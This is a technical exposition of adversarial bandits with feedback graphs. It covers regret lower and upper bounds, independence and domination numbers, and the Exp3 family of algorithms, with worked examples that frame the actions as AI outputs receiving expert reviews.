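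In a **strongly observable graph**, the adversary embeds a bandit problem in a largest independent set, which has α actions. Every action outside the set has a loss of 1. Losses inside the set are coin flips with mean ½, except for one action whose mean is ½ − ε. No action in the set reveals another's loss, so the learner has to try each one about 1/ε² times to find the better action, which takes about α/ε² rounds in total. If ε is about √(α/T), the search takes roughly all T rounds. The learner loses about ε per round during the search, so its regret is of order √(αT).

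The original argument is for graphs whose edges run both ways. *From Bandits to Experts: A Tale of Domination and Independence* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2013) extends it to one-way edges by adding the reverse of every edge. The added edges only give the learner more information and leave α unchanged, so the original graph is at least as hard. The same reasoning applies to adding missing self-loops.

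Mannor and Shamir's version of the bound, restated by Kocák and Carpentier, has explicit constants. The regret is at least 0.06√(αT) if T is at least 374α³. For graph A, with α = 3, this applies from 10,098 rounds, and the minimum regret at that point is about 10. The corresponding upper bound is in the hundreds, so the theorem is much more useful for comparing graphs than for predicting an actual loss.

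In a **weakly observable graph**, some action, say action 1, has no self-loop, and at least one other action, say action 2, doesn't reveal it. The adversary gives action 2 an average loss of ½, action 1 an average loss of either ½ − ε or ½ + ε, and every other action a loss of 1. The learner should play the better of the first two, but playing either reveals nothing about action 1. To learn which is better, it has to play a third action about 1/ε² times, losing roughly an extra ½ each time. Otherwise it risks playing the worse action throughout, which adds about εT to its loss. The adversary sets ε near T^(−1/3), which makes both extra losses of order T^(2/3). Alon and colleagues obtain a lower bound of T^(2/3)/8 on the regret.

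The dependence on δ comes from hiding a larger problem among the weakly observable actions. These actions contain an independent set of at least δ/(50 ln K) members, and no single action reveals more than ln K of them. Up to logarithms, the learner therefore needs δ/ε² bad choices to find the best member. The regret from these choices equals the εT regret of not finding it when ε = (δ/T)^(1/3).

Learning with paid reviews is slightly easier than the problem constructed in the proof, because a reviewed copy is worse than its unreviewed copy only by the fee c, while the adversary in the proof can make the revealing actions as bad as it chooses. Repeating the argument with c in place of ½ gives a regret of order c^(1/3)T^(2/3), ignoring the effect of the graph. The exponent of T stays the same, but lowering the fee from 1 to 0.1 cuts the regret by slightly more than half.

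### Games too short for the theorem

The condition T ≥ K³ allows at most 21 actions at 10,000 rounds and requires a billion rounds for 1,000 output types. For strongly observable graphs, on the order of α³ rounds is enough, but this is still about a million for 100 unrelated groups.

The hidden bandit problem explains the cube in α³. That argument assumes that the learner searches inside the independent set, but the learner could also use actions outside it. If one hub reveals the whole set, using it 1/ε² times is enough. With ε = √(α/T), this takes T/α uses, each adding about ½ to the regret. Using the hub therefore adds more regret than searching inside the set only if T/α is larger than √(αT), which happens when T exceeds α³. In shorter games the hub adds less regret, and √(αT) overstates the minimax regret.

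Exploring through hubs is worthwhile roughly when T < α³/γ², where γ is the domination number. A learner that explores through a smallest dominating set, and otherwise uses the output that looks best, can achieve regret of order γ^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithms. This is smaller than √(αT) when T is below that threshold.

Suppose there are ten hub outputs. Reviewing a hub also reveals the losses of 100 other outputs, different for each hub, and reviewing one of those reveals only its own loss. Then α is 1,000, γ is 10, and the two rates are equal at 10 million rounds. At one million rounds, the rate for exploring through the hubs is about 21,500, compared with 31,600 for √(αT). At 100 million rounds, the hub rate is the larger one, at about 464,000 compared with 316,000.

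Kocák and Carpentier replaced this rough comparison with an exact result, up to logarithmic factors, for every T and every graph in which all actions have self-loops. The minimax regret is of order

$$R^* = \max_{I}\ \min_{J \subseteq I}\ \max\left\{\sqrt{\delta^I(J)\,T},\ \ \delta^V(I \setminus J)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\right\}$$

In this formula, δ^I(J) is the smallest number of actions within I that together reveal all of J, and δ^V(I∖J) is the smallest number of actions from anywhere in the graph that together reveal the rest of I.

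In the formula, the adversary picks a set I of nearly equal actions and makes all other actions bad. The learner splits I into a subset J and the rest. It learns about the actions in J by using promising actions, so each observation adds little to the regret. It learns about the rest of I by using whichever actions reveal the most, even if they are bad. When the graph has a single hub, the learner can put all the other actions in J, which gives √(αT), or none of them, which gives T^(2/3). The second option is better whenever T is below α³. Once T reaches α³, R* equals √(αT) for every graph of this type.

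Sometimes the best strategy combines the two methods. Kocák and Carpentier consider a hub with N₁ neighbours alongside N₂ isolated actions, and find a regret of order T^(2/3) + √(N₂T), or √((N₁ + N₂)T) if that is smaller. If N₁ is 1,000, N₂ is 50 and T is one million, the first expression is about 17,000. √(αT) is about 32,000 and, with a domination number of 51, γ^(1/3)T^(2/3) is about 37,000. The rough rule T = α³/γ² puts the switch at 445,000 rounds, so a learner following it would ignore the hub. The better strategy is to use the hub to learn about its 1,000 neighbours and to try the 50 isolated actions directly.

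In an oversight problem, the hub might be a long reference answer that contains most of the shorter ones. Using it in place of a better answer for a while can be worthwhile, depending on how many of the remaining candidates' losses it reveals and how many rounds are left to use that information. The size of the whole graph alone doesn't determine this.

The result gives weak numerical guarantees because its upper bound includes a factor of 240,000 and a high power of ln K. It also doesn't cover systems that send out several outputs at once. *Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback* (2025) studies a learner that uses S actions in every round. Its lower bound requires T to be at least α³/S and at least S, and the paper leaves the exact regret in shorter games as an open problem.

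### What the logarithms hide

When a bound is stated "up to logarithmic factors", the omitted factors can be large. For strongly observable graphs, Alon and colleagues' 2015 upper bound is of order √(αT) ln(KT). For graph A and 10,000 rounds, √(αT) is 173 and ln(KT) is 11.7, so the product is about 2,000.

Much of this disappears when all edges run both ways. The bound of order √(αT(1 + ln(K/α))) from Eldowa and colleagues then applies to every strongly observable graph, even one with missing self-loops. Up to constants, it matches the minimax regret for full information and for bandit feedback. With bandit feedback, K/α is 1, so the logarithm is zero.

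They also show that some logarithm is necessary whenever α is less than K, at least if the graph can change between rounds. Their proof treats each action as a combination of choices. With K = 8 and α = 2, an action consists of three yes-or-no choices. Only one of the three counts in each round, and the graph joins the actions that agree on it, forming two groups of four. A policy with three settings, each relevant to a different kind of question, would produce the same structure. This gives a lower bound of order √(αT ln K/ln α). With 1,000 actions and α = 30, the factor multiplying αT is about 2.0 in the lower bound and 4.5 in the upper bound.

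Chen, He and Zhang's lower bound for grouped graphs closes part of the remaining gap. When the groups are of equal size, it matches Eldowa and colleagues' upper bound, up to constants. So for any K and α that allow equal groups, the refined bound is the best possible on some graph, but not on every graph. For example, if 1,000 outputs form one group of 990 and ten groups of one, the refined bound gives 778 for 10,000 rounds, while the formula for groups gives 372. The formula for groups is tighter here because it uses the size of each group, not just K and α.

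The refinement concerns how regret scales, and it may not improve the guarantee for a small problem. With the constants in the theorems, Eldowa and colleagues' bound for graph A is about 1,050, while the bound of √(2αT ln K) in the 2013 paper by Alon and colleagues is 386. The 2013 bound has a larger logarithm but a smaller constant.

For one-way edges, the bounds have extra logarithms. The sum over actions of (probability of choosing the action) / (probability of observing its loss) was at most α in graph A, but with one-way edges it can exceed α. In the earlier example of 12 outputs in a line, each output reveals itself and all those after it. If the learner chooses the last output with probability 1/2, the one before it with probability 1/4, and so on, with 1/2048 for each of the first two, the sum is 6.5 although α is 1. The learner can avoid such cases by sometimes choosing at random,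 but the bound then includes a logarithm that depends on T. Eldowa and colleagues sketch a way to replace this logarithm with an additional factor of ln K. They expect that tighter guarantees are possible, particularly for graphs with few one-way edges.

For weakly observable graphs, the 2015 upper bound is of order (δ ln K)^(1/3)T^(2/3), while the lower bound has δ/ln²K in place of δ ln K, so the two differ by a factor of ln K. In *Understanding Bandits with Graph Feedback* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues narrow the gap by allowing fractions of an action in the dominating set. Each action gets a weight between 0 and 1, and for every action without a self-loop, the weights of the actions that reveal it must sum to at least 1. The smallest total weight that satisfies these constraints is the fractional weak domination number, δ\*.

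Suppose three outputs have no self-loops, and each of three possible checks reveals a different pair of them. Two checks are needed to cover all three outputs, so δ is 2. Giving each check a weight of ½ also covers them, with a total weight of 1.5, which is δ\*. A learner that explores with only two of the checks, equally often, sees one output every time and the other two half the time. If it uses all three equally often, it sees every output two-thirds of the time. In general, 1/δ\* is the highest frequency with which exploration can guarantee that each of these outputs is observed.

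The upper bound of Chen, Huang and colleagues replaces δ with δ\*, which can be smaller by a factor of up to order ln K. Their lower bound is of order (δ\*)^(1/3)T^(2/3) for long enough games on trees and on graphs where only a limited number of actions reveal any given action, such as similarity graphs with small groups. On these graphs, the remaining gap is only a factor of (ln K)^(1/3).

They also correct a detail in the 2015 definition, which requires the dominating set to cover only the weakly observable actions. The set could then be a single action that has no self-loop and that all the others reveal. A learner exploring with this action alone would never see its loss. Requiring the set to cover every action without a self-loop fixes this and changes δ by at most one.

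All these rates are for the worst possible losses. For losses drawn from fixed distributions, *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (Lee and Yoo, 2026) proves a regret bound of order δ\* ln T/Δ², up to logarithms of K, where Δ is again the gap between the best action and the second best. The same algorithm keeps a worst-case guarantee of order (δ\*)^(1/3)T^(2/3). The bound for fixed distributions is the lower of the two only over many rounds. With δ\* = 3 and Δ = 0.1, it is about 2,800 at 10,000 rounds, compared with 669 for the worst-case bound. At one million rounds it is about 4,100, compared with 14,400.

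### Computing α and δ

A computer can find α and δ exactly by systematic search when the graph has a few dozen actions. Large graphs are harder, and α and δ behave very differently on them.

The independence number is NP-hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of K^0.99 of the true value on every graph with K actions, and the same holds for any other fixed exponent below 1. With 1,000 actions, that factor is about 933, so even this guarantee would be almost useless.

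Real similarity graphs are usually easier to handle than the worst case, and we can often bound α from above and below. The size of any independent set is a lower bound. If we divide the actions into groups in which every pair has an edge, the number of groups is an upper bound, because an independent set can contain at most one action from each group. If 1,000 outputs fall into 40 such groups, α is at most 40. If we can also pick one output from each group with no edges between the picks, α is exactly 40.

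Finding the exact domination number is also NP-hard, but a greedy method approximates it. The method repeatedly picks the action that reveals the most uncovered actions, until all are covered. The 2013 paper notes that the resulting set is at most 1 + ln K times as large as the smallest one. The same method works for δ if it counts only the actions that need covering. For 1,000 actions the factor is 7.9, and because regret depends on the cube root of the set's size, using the greedy set at most doubles the regret bound.

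The fractional number δ\* is easier still to compute, because it is the optimal value of a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The learner can also use the program's optimal weights to set how often it plays each action when it explores. For short games, Kocák and Carpentier use linear programs together with the greedy method to find a suitable split between direct exploration and exploration through hubs, without computing R\* exactly.

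An operator needs the independence number α to predict the regret, but not to run a good algorithm. Eldowa and colleagues' algorithm starts with a guess of 1 for α and doubles it whenever the observation probabilities show that it was too low. When the edges run both ways, the algorithm achieves their refined bound up to a constant factor and a small additive term.

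## Learning when every choice comes with a review

When experts review every output the learner uses, and each review reveals that output's loss, every action has a self-loop and regret can be of order √(αT). Almost all algorithms that achieve this rate are versions of Exp3. They differ in what they need to know about the graph and in how they stop rare observations from producing huge loss estimates.

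### One round, step by step

The basic algorithm gives every action a weight, which starts at 1. Each round then has five steps:

1. The learner picks action i with probability p(i), which is i's share of the total weight.
2. It observes the losses of all the actions that its choice reveals.
3. For each action i, it adds up the probabilities of all the actions that reveal i. The sum, P(i), is the probability of observing i's loss.
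4. It estimates each observed loss as ℓ(i)/P(i) and each unobserved loss as 0.
5. It multiplies each weight by e^(−η × estimate).

In the first round on graph A, with three answers in four wordings each, every output has probability 1/12. The learner observes an output's loss if it picks any of the four wordings of the same answer, so P(i) is 1/3. Suppose it picks a wording of the first answer, and the review shows a loss of 0.6 for that wording and losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the other three. Dividing each loss by 1/3 gives estimates of 1.8, 0.6, 1.5 and 2.7, and the other eight outputs get 0. An output with a loss of 0.6 gets an estimate of 1.8 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average estimate is 0.6.

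For 10,000 rounds, a suitable learning rate is 0.0129. The four weights fall to 0.977, 0.992, 0.981 and 0.966, and the probability of using the first answer in any wording falls from 33.3 to 32.9 percent. Even the wording with a loss of 0.2 becomes slightly less likely, because unreviewed outputs count as having no loss. This effect evens out in the rounds when the reviewers see the other answers.

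### From the estimates to √(αT)

The regret bound follows from Hedge's analysis with the estimates, here called x(i), in place of the true losses. In one round, the total weight changes by the factor Σ p(i)e^(−ηx(i)). Because e^(−z) is at most 1 − z + z²/2 when z is not negative, this factor is at most 1 − ηΣp(i)x(i) + (η²/2)Σp(i)x(i)². Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives, for every action k,

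$$\sum_{t}\sum_i p_t(i)\,x_t(i) - \sum_{t} x_t(k) \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t}\sum_i p_t(i)\,x_t(i)^2$$

This is a second-order bound, so called because it contains the squares of the estimates. The estimates are right on average, so the left side averages to the regret against action k. The average of x(i)² is ℓ(i)²/P(i), which is at most 1/P(i). The result, which the 2013 paper by Alon and colleagues uses as its starting point, is

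$$R_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}[Q_t], \qquad Q_t = \sum_i \frac{p_t(i)}{P_t(i)}$$

In the example, each of the 12 terms of Q is (1/12)/(1/3) = 1/4, so Q is 3.

If all edges run both ways, Q is at most α whatever the learner's probabilities are. Mannor and Shamir prove this by shifting probability between two actions that have positive probability and reveal each other, keeping their total fixed. Every term of Q is a convex function of the amount shifted, so Q is largest when one of the two actions has probability 0. Repeating this step moves all the probability onto an independent set without lowering Q. The learner then observes each action in the set only by choosing it, so each contributes 1 to Q, and there are at most α of them.

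With Q ≤ α, the bound becomes ln K/η + ηαT/2. Setting η = √(2 ln K/(αT)) gives √(2αT ln K), which is 386 for graph A over 10,000 rounds.

With one-way edges, Q can exceed α. For the line of 12 outputs, Q was 6.5 although α is 1. Alon and colleagues show that Q is at most 4α ln(4K/(αε)) if every action has a probability of at least ε. This bound is useful mainly for large graphs. If the learner explores uniformly in one percent of rounds, the bound is 44 for the line of 12 outputs, which is worse than the obvious bound of K = 12. For a line of 1,000 outputs, it is 79, well below K = 1,000.

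### What each algorithm needs to know

**ExpBan** needs a clique partition of a fixed graph. It runs a separate copy of Hedge inside each clique, where any choice reveals every loss in that clique, and uses Exp3 to choose among the cliques. With c cliques, the regret is of order √(cT ln K). ExpBan is easy to build from standard parts, but it doesn't use the edges between cliques. On the line of 12 outputs, every clique is a single output, so ExpBan is the same as Exp3.

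**ELP** needs the whole graph before each choice. It mixes Hedge's probabilities with exploration probabilities, which it finds by solving a linear program that maximizes the chance of observing the action least likely to be observed. On graph A, the best solution gives each group a total exploration probability of 1/3. In general, an exploration round can reveal each loss with probability at least 1/α if the learner chooses uniformly from a largest independent set, because any action whose loss no member revealed could be added to make a larger one. With two-way edges, ELP's regret is of order √(αT ln K).

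Mannor and Shamir compared ExpBan and ELP with Exp3 in a simulation with 300 randomly linked actions. For each link probability, they averaged 10 runs of 30,000 rounds, with all parameters at their theoretically best settings. The results varied very little between runs. ELP did best at intermediate link densities. At a link probability of 0.05, there were still too few links to make much difference.

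The results support the theory's ranking of the algorithms, but the problem was much easier than the worst case. Rewards came from fixed distributions, and the best action earned 0.25 more per round than any other. Choosing at random in every round would have given a regret of about 7,500, which is below Exp3's worst-case bound of about 10,100.

**Exp3-SET**, from the 2013 paper, consists of the five steps above, with no exploration. It uses the graph only in step 3, after the choice. When all edges run both ways, its regret bound is the √(2αT ln K) derived above, so ELP's linear program is unnecessary in that case. For one-way edges, the guarantee replaces α with the size of the largest set of outputs whose edges contain no cycle. On a line, this set contains every output.

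**Exp3-DOM**, from the same paper, has a regret bound that depends on α even when edges are one-way. The bound is of order ln K √(αT ln(KT)). The algorithm needs the graph before each choice because it explores through a dominating set. For a line of 1,000 outputs and 10,000 rounds, its bound is about 2,800, ignoring constants, while the Exp3-SET bound is about 11,800, which is more than any learner could lose. For 12 outputs, the bounds are 850 for Exp3-DOM and 772 for Exp3-SET, so knowing the graph in advance doesn't improve the guarantee.

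**Exp3.G**, from the 2015 paper, also works when some actions have no self-loop, if the graph is strongly observable. On such graphs, it picks an action uniformly at random in a fraction γ of rounds, with γ = √(1/(αT)) and η = 2γ, and it needs the graph only after choosing.

An action without a self-loop is difficult when the learner uses it most of the time. If the learner uses it in 98 percent of rounds, it observes the action's loss in only 2 percent, and the action's term in Q is 0.98/0.02 = 49. Hedge's probabilities depend only on differences between estimates, so Exp3.G's analysis can avoid this problem by replacing the squared estimates in the second-order bound with squared distances from the average estimate. When only one action has a non-zero estimate, this multiplies its term by 1 − p(i), and 49 becomes 0.98. The argument requires that the estimates for actions without self-loops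 never exceed 1/η, which the uniform exploration ensures.

This generality comes with a large constant in the bound. The proof's constants put the bound for graph A above 20,000 for 10,000 rounds, so it guarantees nothing. In practice, the algorithm on graph A is Exp3-SET with uniform exploration added in about 58 of the 10,000 rounds.

**Exp3-IX** handles one-way edges without any exploration, as long as every action has a self-loop. It changes only step 4, dividing the observed loss by P(i) + γ instead of P(i). *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (Kocák, Neu and colleagues, 2014) describes the method as "merely pretending to explore".

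The estimates are now too low on average, but this bias does little harm. The best action's estimated loss is too low, which can only make the learner more likely to choose it. The learner's estimated loss is also too low, by at most γQ per round, which adds little to the regret bound. Rarely observed actions now contribute much less to Q, because its denominators also become P(i) + γ. For the 12 outputs in a line, γ = 0.01 lowers Q from 6.5 to 3.6. If 1,000 outputs follow the same pattern of probabilities, Q falls from about 500 to 3.6.

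Exp3-IX also tunes η and γ without using T or α, by setting both to √(ln K/(K + the sum of all past Q)). In the first round on graph A, both equal 0.455, and an observed loss of 0.6 gives an estimate of 0.76 instead of 1.8. After 10,000 rounds, γ is about 0.009, and the same loss with the same observation probability gives 1.75. The regret is at most 4√((K + ΣQ) ln K), or about 1,090 for graph A.

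| Algorithm | Needed before each choice | Takes the place of K with two-way edges | With one-way edges | Allows missing self-loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpBan | a clique partition | number of cliques | number of cliques | no |
| ELP | the graph | α | clique-partition number | no |
| Exp3-SET | nothing | α | largest set without a cycle | no |
| Exp3-DOM | the graph | α | α | no |
| Exp3.G | nothing | α | α | if strongly observable |
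| Exp3-IX | nothing | α | α | no |

The table leaves out logarithmic factors. If the graph of similar outputs is fixed and similarity runs both ways, Exp3-SET is the simplest choice and has the smallest guaranteed regret. If some edges run only one way, or the operator doesn't know in advance how many rounds there will be, Exp3-IX is the better default. Exp3.G is the natural choice if a review can't establish the loss of some output when that output is used, but using any other output reveals it.

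### A guarantee for a single run

The bounds so far apply to regret averaged over the learner's random draws, but an operator sees only one run. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improved High-Probability Regret for Adversarial Bandits with Time-Varying Feedback Graphs* that algorithms with nearly optimal expected regret can still have regret proportional to T with a constant probability. The average stays low only because the learner beats the best single action by a wide margin in other runs.

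Large estimates can cause such bad runs. Suppose the learner observes a good output with probability 1/1,000, and the output has a loss of 1 that time. Its estimated loss is then 1,000, and the learner may avoid it for a very long time. Exp3-IX limits this effect because no estimate can exceed 1/γ, which is 100 when γ is 0.01.

According to Valko, Neu proved in 2015 that Exp3-IX has regret of order √(αT) with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. Neu's bound also contained a term of order K. Luo and colleagues analyze the same algorithm more finely and show that α can replace K in this term.

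The improvement matters when the actions are policies. Suppose a million policies each answer every question with one of 12 replies. Policies that give the same reply reveal each other's losses, so α is at most 12 in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, √(αT) is at most about 346, but an extra term of order one million would make the guarantee worthless. The new analysis reduces that term to order 12.

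Luo and colleagues also cover strongly observable graphs in which some actions lack self-loops, so the learner doesn't see their losses when it uses them. A learner that uses such an action most of the time rarely sees its loss, and underestimating this loss would encourage the learner to continue. Their algorithm therefore raises the loss estimate for such an action whenever its probability exceeds one half, which keeps the learner from relying on it for too long.

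### Losses that follow fixed distributions

If the losses come from fixed distributions, a learner can eventually settle on the best output, and its regret can grow as slowly as a power of ln T. Operators rarely know in advance whether the losses will be this stable. Best-of-both-worlds algorithms achieve low regret when they are, and still guarantee regret of order √T, up to logarithms, when the losses are adversarial.

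*Nearly Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) obtains both guarantees by changing Exp3.G's learning rate. The new rate depends on the entropy of the learner's probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely and near zero when one action has almost all the probability. While the probabilities are spread out, the learning rate and the exploration rate fall roughly as 1/√t, as in a worst-case algorithm. Once the probability concentrates on one action, both rates fall faster, so the learner stops exploring.

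The analysis limits the regret to c√N, where N is roughly the expected number of rounds in which the learner doesn't choose the best action and c² is of order α ln T (ln KT)². Since N can't exceed T, the regret is always at most c√T. If the losses have fixed distributions, each of the N rounds adds at least Δ to the regret, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best actions. The regret is then at least ΔN/2, where the factor of ½ allows for the exploration. Together, the two bounds imply that N is at most 4c²/Δ² and the regret is at most 2c²/Δ.

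The second bound is lower than the first only in long games. For graph A and a gap of 0.1, the game must last more than a million rounds, even ignoring constants. Over 10,000 reviews, the guarantees therefore give no reason to prefer this algorithm, although it may still do better in practice when losses are stable.

Its guarantee also weakens gradually when the losses are only mostly stable. If corruption changes the losses by a total of C over the whole game, a regret bound of R becomes R + √(CR), up to constants. For R = 1,000, corrupting every loss in 100 rounds would add about 316. The corruption could come from an attack on the system or from reviewers who are unreliable for a week.

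A second algorithm, Exp3.G++, requires self-loops but makes better use of differences between the gaps. Rouyer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues present it in *A Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2022). The learner maintains a confidence interval for each action's average loss and uses it to estimate the action's gap from the best one. To build an exploration set, it repeatedly adds the listed action with the smallest estimated gap, then removes from the list every action that this one reveals.

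For every action, the exploration set contains an action that reveals its loss and whose estimated gap is no larger. On graph A, for example, the learner would explore each answer through its best wording. This is useful when users receive the outputs, because the learner never has to use a worse output to find out about a bad one.

The regret on fixed distributions is of order (ln T)² times the largest sum of 1/gap over an independent set. Suppose the smallest gap on graph A is 0.05 in the group with the best output and 0.5 in each of the other two. The sum is 20 + 2 + 2 = 24, whereas α/Δ, the corresponding factor in Ito and colleagues' bound, is 60. However, this algorithm benefits only from two-way edges, because its independent sets can contain two actions if only one reveals the other. For outputs in a line, its guarantee is no better than for a bandit problem.

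### Several outputs in each round

A system may show each user two or three outputs and have all of them reviewed. *Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback* shows that if a learner uses S actions per round and suffers the sum of their losses, the best possible regret is of order S√T + √(αST), up to logarithmic factors, in long enough games. With two outputs per round on graph A, this formula gives about 445 for 10,000 rounds. It would give 690 without any edges between outputs, and 341 if each review revealed every loss.

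The proof of the lower bound for the second term splits a largest independent set into S parts and embeds a separate bandit problem in each. Each part has α/S actions and contributes regret of order √(αT/S), so the total is of order √(αST).

The learner now has to decide which outputs to show together, as well as how often to show each one. Suppose that on graph A each of the 12 outputs should appear with probability 1/6. The learner could always show two wordings of the same answer, or always show two different answers. With two wordings of the same answer, the reviewers see a given answer in a third of the rounds, and a loss of 0.6 becomes an estimate of 1.8. With two different answers, they see it in two thirds of the rounds, and the estimate is 0.9. Both estimates are right on average, but the average square of the second is half that of the first.

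The algorithm therefore draws its outputs so that using one never makes using another more likely. A known rounding procedure does this efficiently for any target probabilities. The paper also proves that the standard algorithm, which only matches the probabilities, can have higher regret than necessary on some graphs.

### When the best output is rarely wrong

A guarantee of order √(αT) is the same whether the best output fails in half the rounds or almost never. First-order bounds, also called small-loss bounds, replace T with L\*, the total loss of the best output. If the best output on graph A has a total loss of 100 over 10,000 rounds, √(αL\*) is 17, compared with 173 for √(αT).

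The second-order bound above doesn't give this result. Suppose that, under bandit feedback, the learner uses a flawless output in 99 percent of rounds and one with a loss of 1 in the rest. The learner's average loss is only 0.01 per round. But the worse output contributes 0.01 × 1/0.01 = 1 to the sum of squares in every round, so the bound grows with T no matter how good the best output is.

The first solutions limited such contributions by grouping actions. For graphs with two-way edges, *Small-loss bounds for online learning with partial information* (2017) temporarily freezes actions with low probabilities. With a fixed graph, it achieves regret of order √(κL\*), where κ is the clique-partition number. *A Closer Look at Small-loss Bounds for Bandits with Graph Feedback* (2020) extends the guarantee to one-way edges. It runs a learner on each clique and a master algorithm that chooses among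 them, much like ExpBan. It needs the partition as input, and the bound weakens as the number of cliques grows.

For 1,000 outputs in a line, κ is 1,000 but α is 1. With L\* = 100 and 10,000 rounds, √(κL\*) is 316, which is worse than the ordinary √(αT) = 100. The rule Zhang and colleagues propose has a regret of order √(αL\*) + α, which is 11 here. All three figures omit constants and logarithms.

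Their algorithm updates the weights as Exp3 does but doesn't sample from the resulting probabilities p. It samples from adjusted probabilities q that satisfy

$$q(i) \;\propto\; p(i)\cdot\frac{Q_i(q)}{Q_i(q)+\eta}$$

Here Q_i(q) is the probability of observing i's loss when the learner samples from q. The multiplier is close to 1 for an action the learner observes often and small for one it observes rarely. Because the observation probabilities also depend on q, q must be a fixed point, meaning that applying the rule to q gives q again.

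Suppose the weights on graph A give the three answers total probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and η is 1/36. The multiplier is 0.97 for the first answer and 0.71 for the second, so the learner uses the first in 93.2 percent of rounds and the second in 6.8 percent. It practically stops using the third. If the first two answers then do badly, the third answer's share of the weight rises, and the learner starts using it again once that share exceeds about 2.6 percent.

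At the fixed point, the extra term in the regret bound for each round equals the learner's own expected loss in that round times a factor of order ηα, up to logarithms. The learner's total loss is L\* plus its regret R, so

$$R \;\lesssim\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \eta\alpha\,(L^* + R)$$

If ηα is small enough, the R term on the right is at most R/2 and can be subtracted from both sides. The remaining bound is of order ln K/η + ηαL\*, and the best choice of η gives √(αL\* ln K). The final bound has an additional α because ηα must be small.

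The exact rule can give an action no chance of being observed, as it would for the third answer in the example, which would make the estimate divide by zero. On some graphs with one-way edges, the factor in the extra term can also be of order ηK even though α is 1. Adding 1/(KT) to the numerator of the multiplier solves both problems. It also makes the fixed point easy to compute, because the learner can start from any positive probabilities and apply the rule repeatedly until the probabilities stop changing. For graph A with η = 1/36 and 10,000 rounds, this takes fewer than 1,400 repetitions per round, each with about 144 operations.

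With the theorem's constants, the regret on graph A is at most 352 when L\* is 100. Over 10,000 rounds, this is slightly better than Exp3-SET's bound of 386. If L\* is still 100 after a million rounds, the bound remains 352, while Exp3-SET's grows to about 3,860. So the rule is most useful for long deployments in which at least one output is almost always right. An operator doesn't need to know L\* or α, because a version of the algorithm starts with guesses and doubles or halves its parameters as the losses come in.

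For strongly observable graphs with missing self-loops, Zhang and colleagues treat all actions with self-loops as a single option, and a master algorithm chooses between it and the remaining actions. The approach can't extend to weakly observable graphs, since *A Closer Look at Small-loss Bounds for Bandits with Graph Feedback* proves that standard first-order bounds are impossible there.

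## Rationing reviews when each one costs something

When expert time is scarce, the operator can't review every output that the learner uses. If each review adds to the learner's loss, regret grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds. It also depends on the weak domination number δ, which is the smallest number of outputs whose reviews together reveal the losses of all K outputs.

### Reviewing a few representatives

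Alon and colleagues handle this class with Exp3.G, the algorithm described above, but explore only within a dominating set. Before the first round, the operator uses the greedy method to find a small set of outputs whose reviews cover all the others. Suppose this set has δ members, here called representatives. Each round then has three steps:

1. With probability γ, the learner picks a representative at random and an expert reviews it. Otherwise the learner draws an output from Hedge's probabilities, and nobody reviews it.
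2. After a review, the learner estimates the losses by importance weighting, as in Exp3-SET. It observes each loss with probability at least γ/δ, so no estimate exceeds δ/γ.
3. The learner updates the weights with learning rate η and recomputes all K probabilities.

Suppose 1,000 outputs fall into 20 groups of 50, and reviewing any output reveals the losses of its whole group. Taking one output from each group gives 20 representatives. For a million rounds, suitable settings are γ = 0.0517 and η = 0.000134. The learner then observes any given loss with probability 0.0517/20, or about 0.0026. An observed loss of 0.6 becomes an estimate of 232 and lowers the output's weight by about 3 percent. No review can lower a weight by more than about 5 percent.

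As in the previous section, the second-order bound depends on Σ q(i)/P(i), where q(i) is Hedge's probability for output i and P(i) is the probability of observing its loss. Every P(i) is at least γ/δ and the q(i) sum to 1, so this sum is at most δ/γ. A review round can also add to the loss, because the user may get a worse output or because the expert's time has a price. If it adds at most 1 in total, the review rounds add at most γT, and

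$$R_T \le \gamma T + \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta\,\delta\,T}{\gamma}$$

The product of the three terms is δT² ln K for any γ and η, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens when γ = (δ ln K/T)^(1/3) and η = γ²/δ, which gives

$$R_T \le 3\,(\delta \ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

The last term has η where the previous section had η/2, because Alon and colleagues use a slightly looser inequality. The sharper inequality would lower the final bound by about a fifth.

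The theorem also requires T to be at least K³ ln K/δ², which is about 17 million rounds in this example. This requirement comes from an extra term, 2ηKT, for outputs that have self-loops but that the dominating set may not cover. When the representatives cover every output, the extra term disappears and the bound also holds at a million rounds.

With 20 representatives, the learner requests about 51,700 reviews over the million rounds, and its regret is at most 155,000. If no review revealed anything about another output, δ would be 1,000, the learner would request about 190,000 reviews, and the regret bound would be 571,000. Reducing δ by a factor of 50 therefore reduces the number of reviews by a factor of only 3.7, the cube root of 50.

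### A fixed number of reviews

Many operators have a review budget instead of a price. Suppose the experts can do m reviews over the T rounds, and the reviews don't affect what users receive. The learner sets γ = m/T, and the first term of the bound drops out. The best η then gives

$$\text{excess loss per round} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{\delta \ln K}{m}}$$

where the excess is measured against the best single output. To guarantee an excess of at most 0.1 in the example, the operator needs 400 × 20 × 6.9, or about 55,000 reviews. Without sharing, the same guarantee takes about 2.8 million reviews, almost three per round. At a fixed accuracy, the saving is the full factor of 50.

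| K = 1,000, T = 1,000,000 | 20 representatives | No sharing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that minimise the total regret bound | 51,700 | 190,000 | 3.7 |
| Excess loss per round with that many reviews | 0.10 | 0.38 | 3.7 |
| Reviews needed for an excess of 0.1 | 55,000 | 2,800,000 | 50 |

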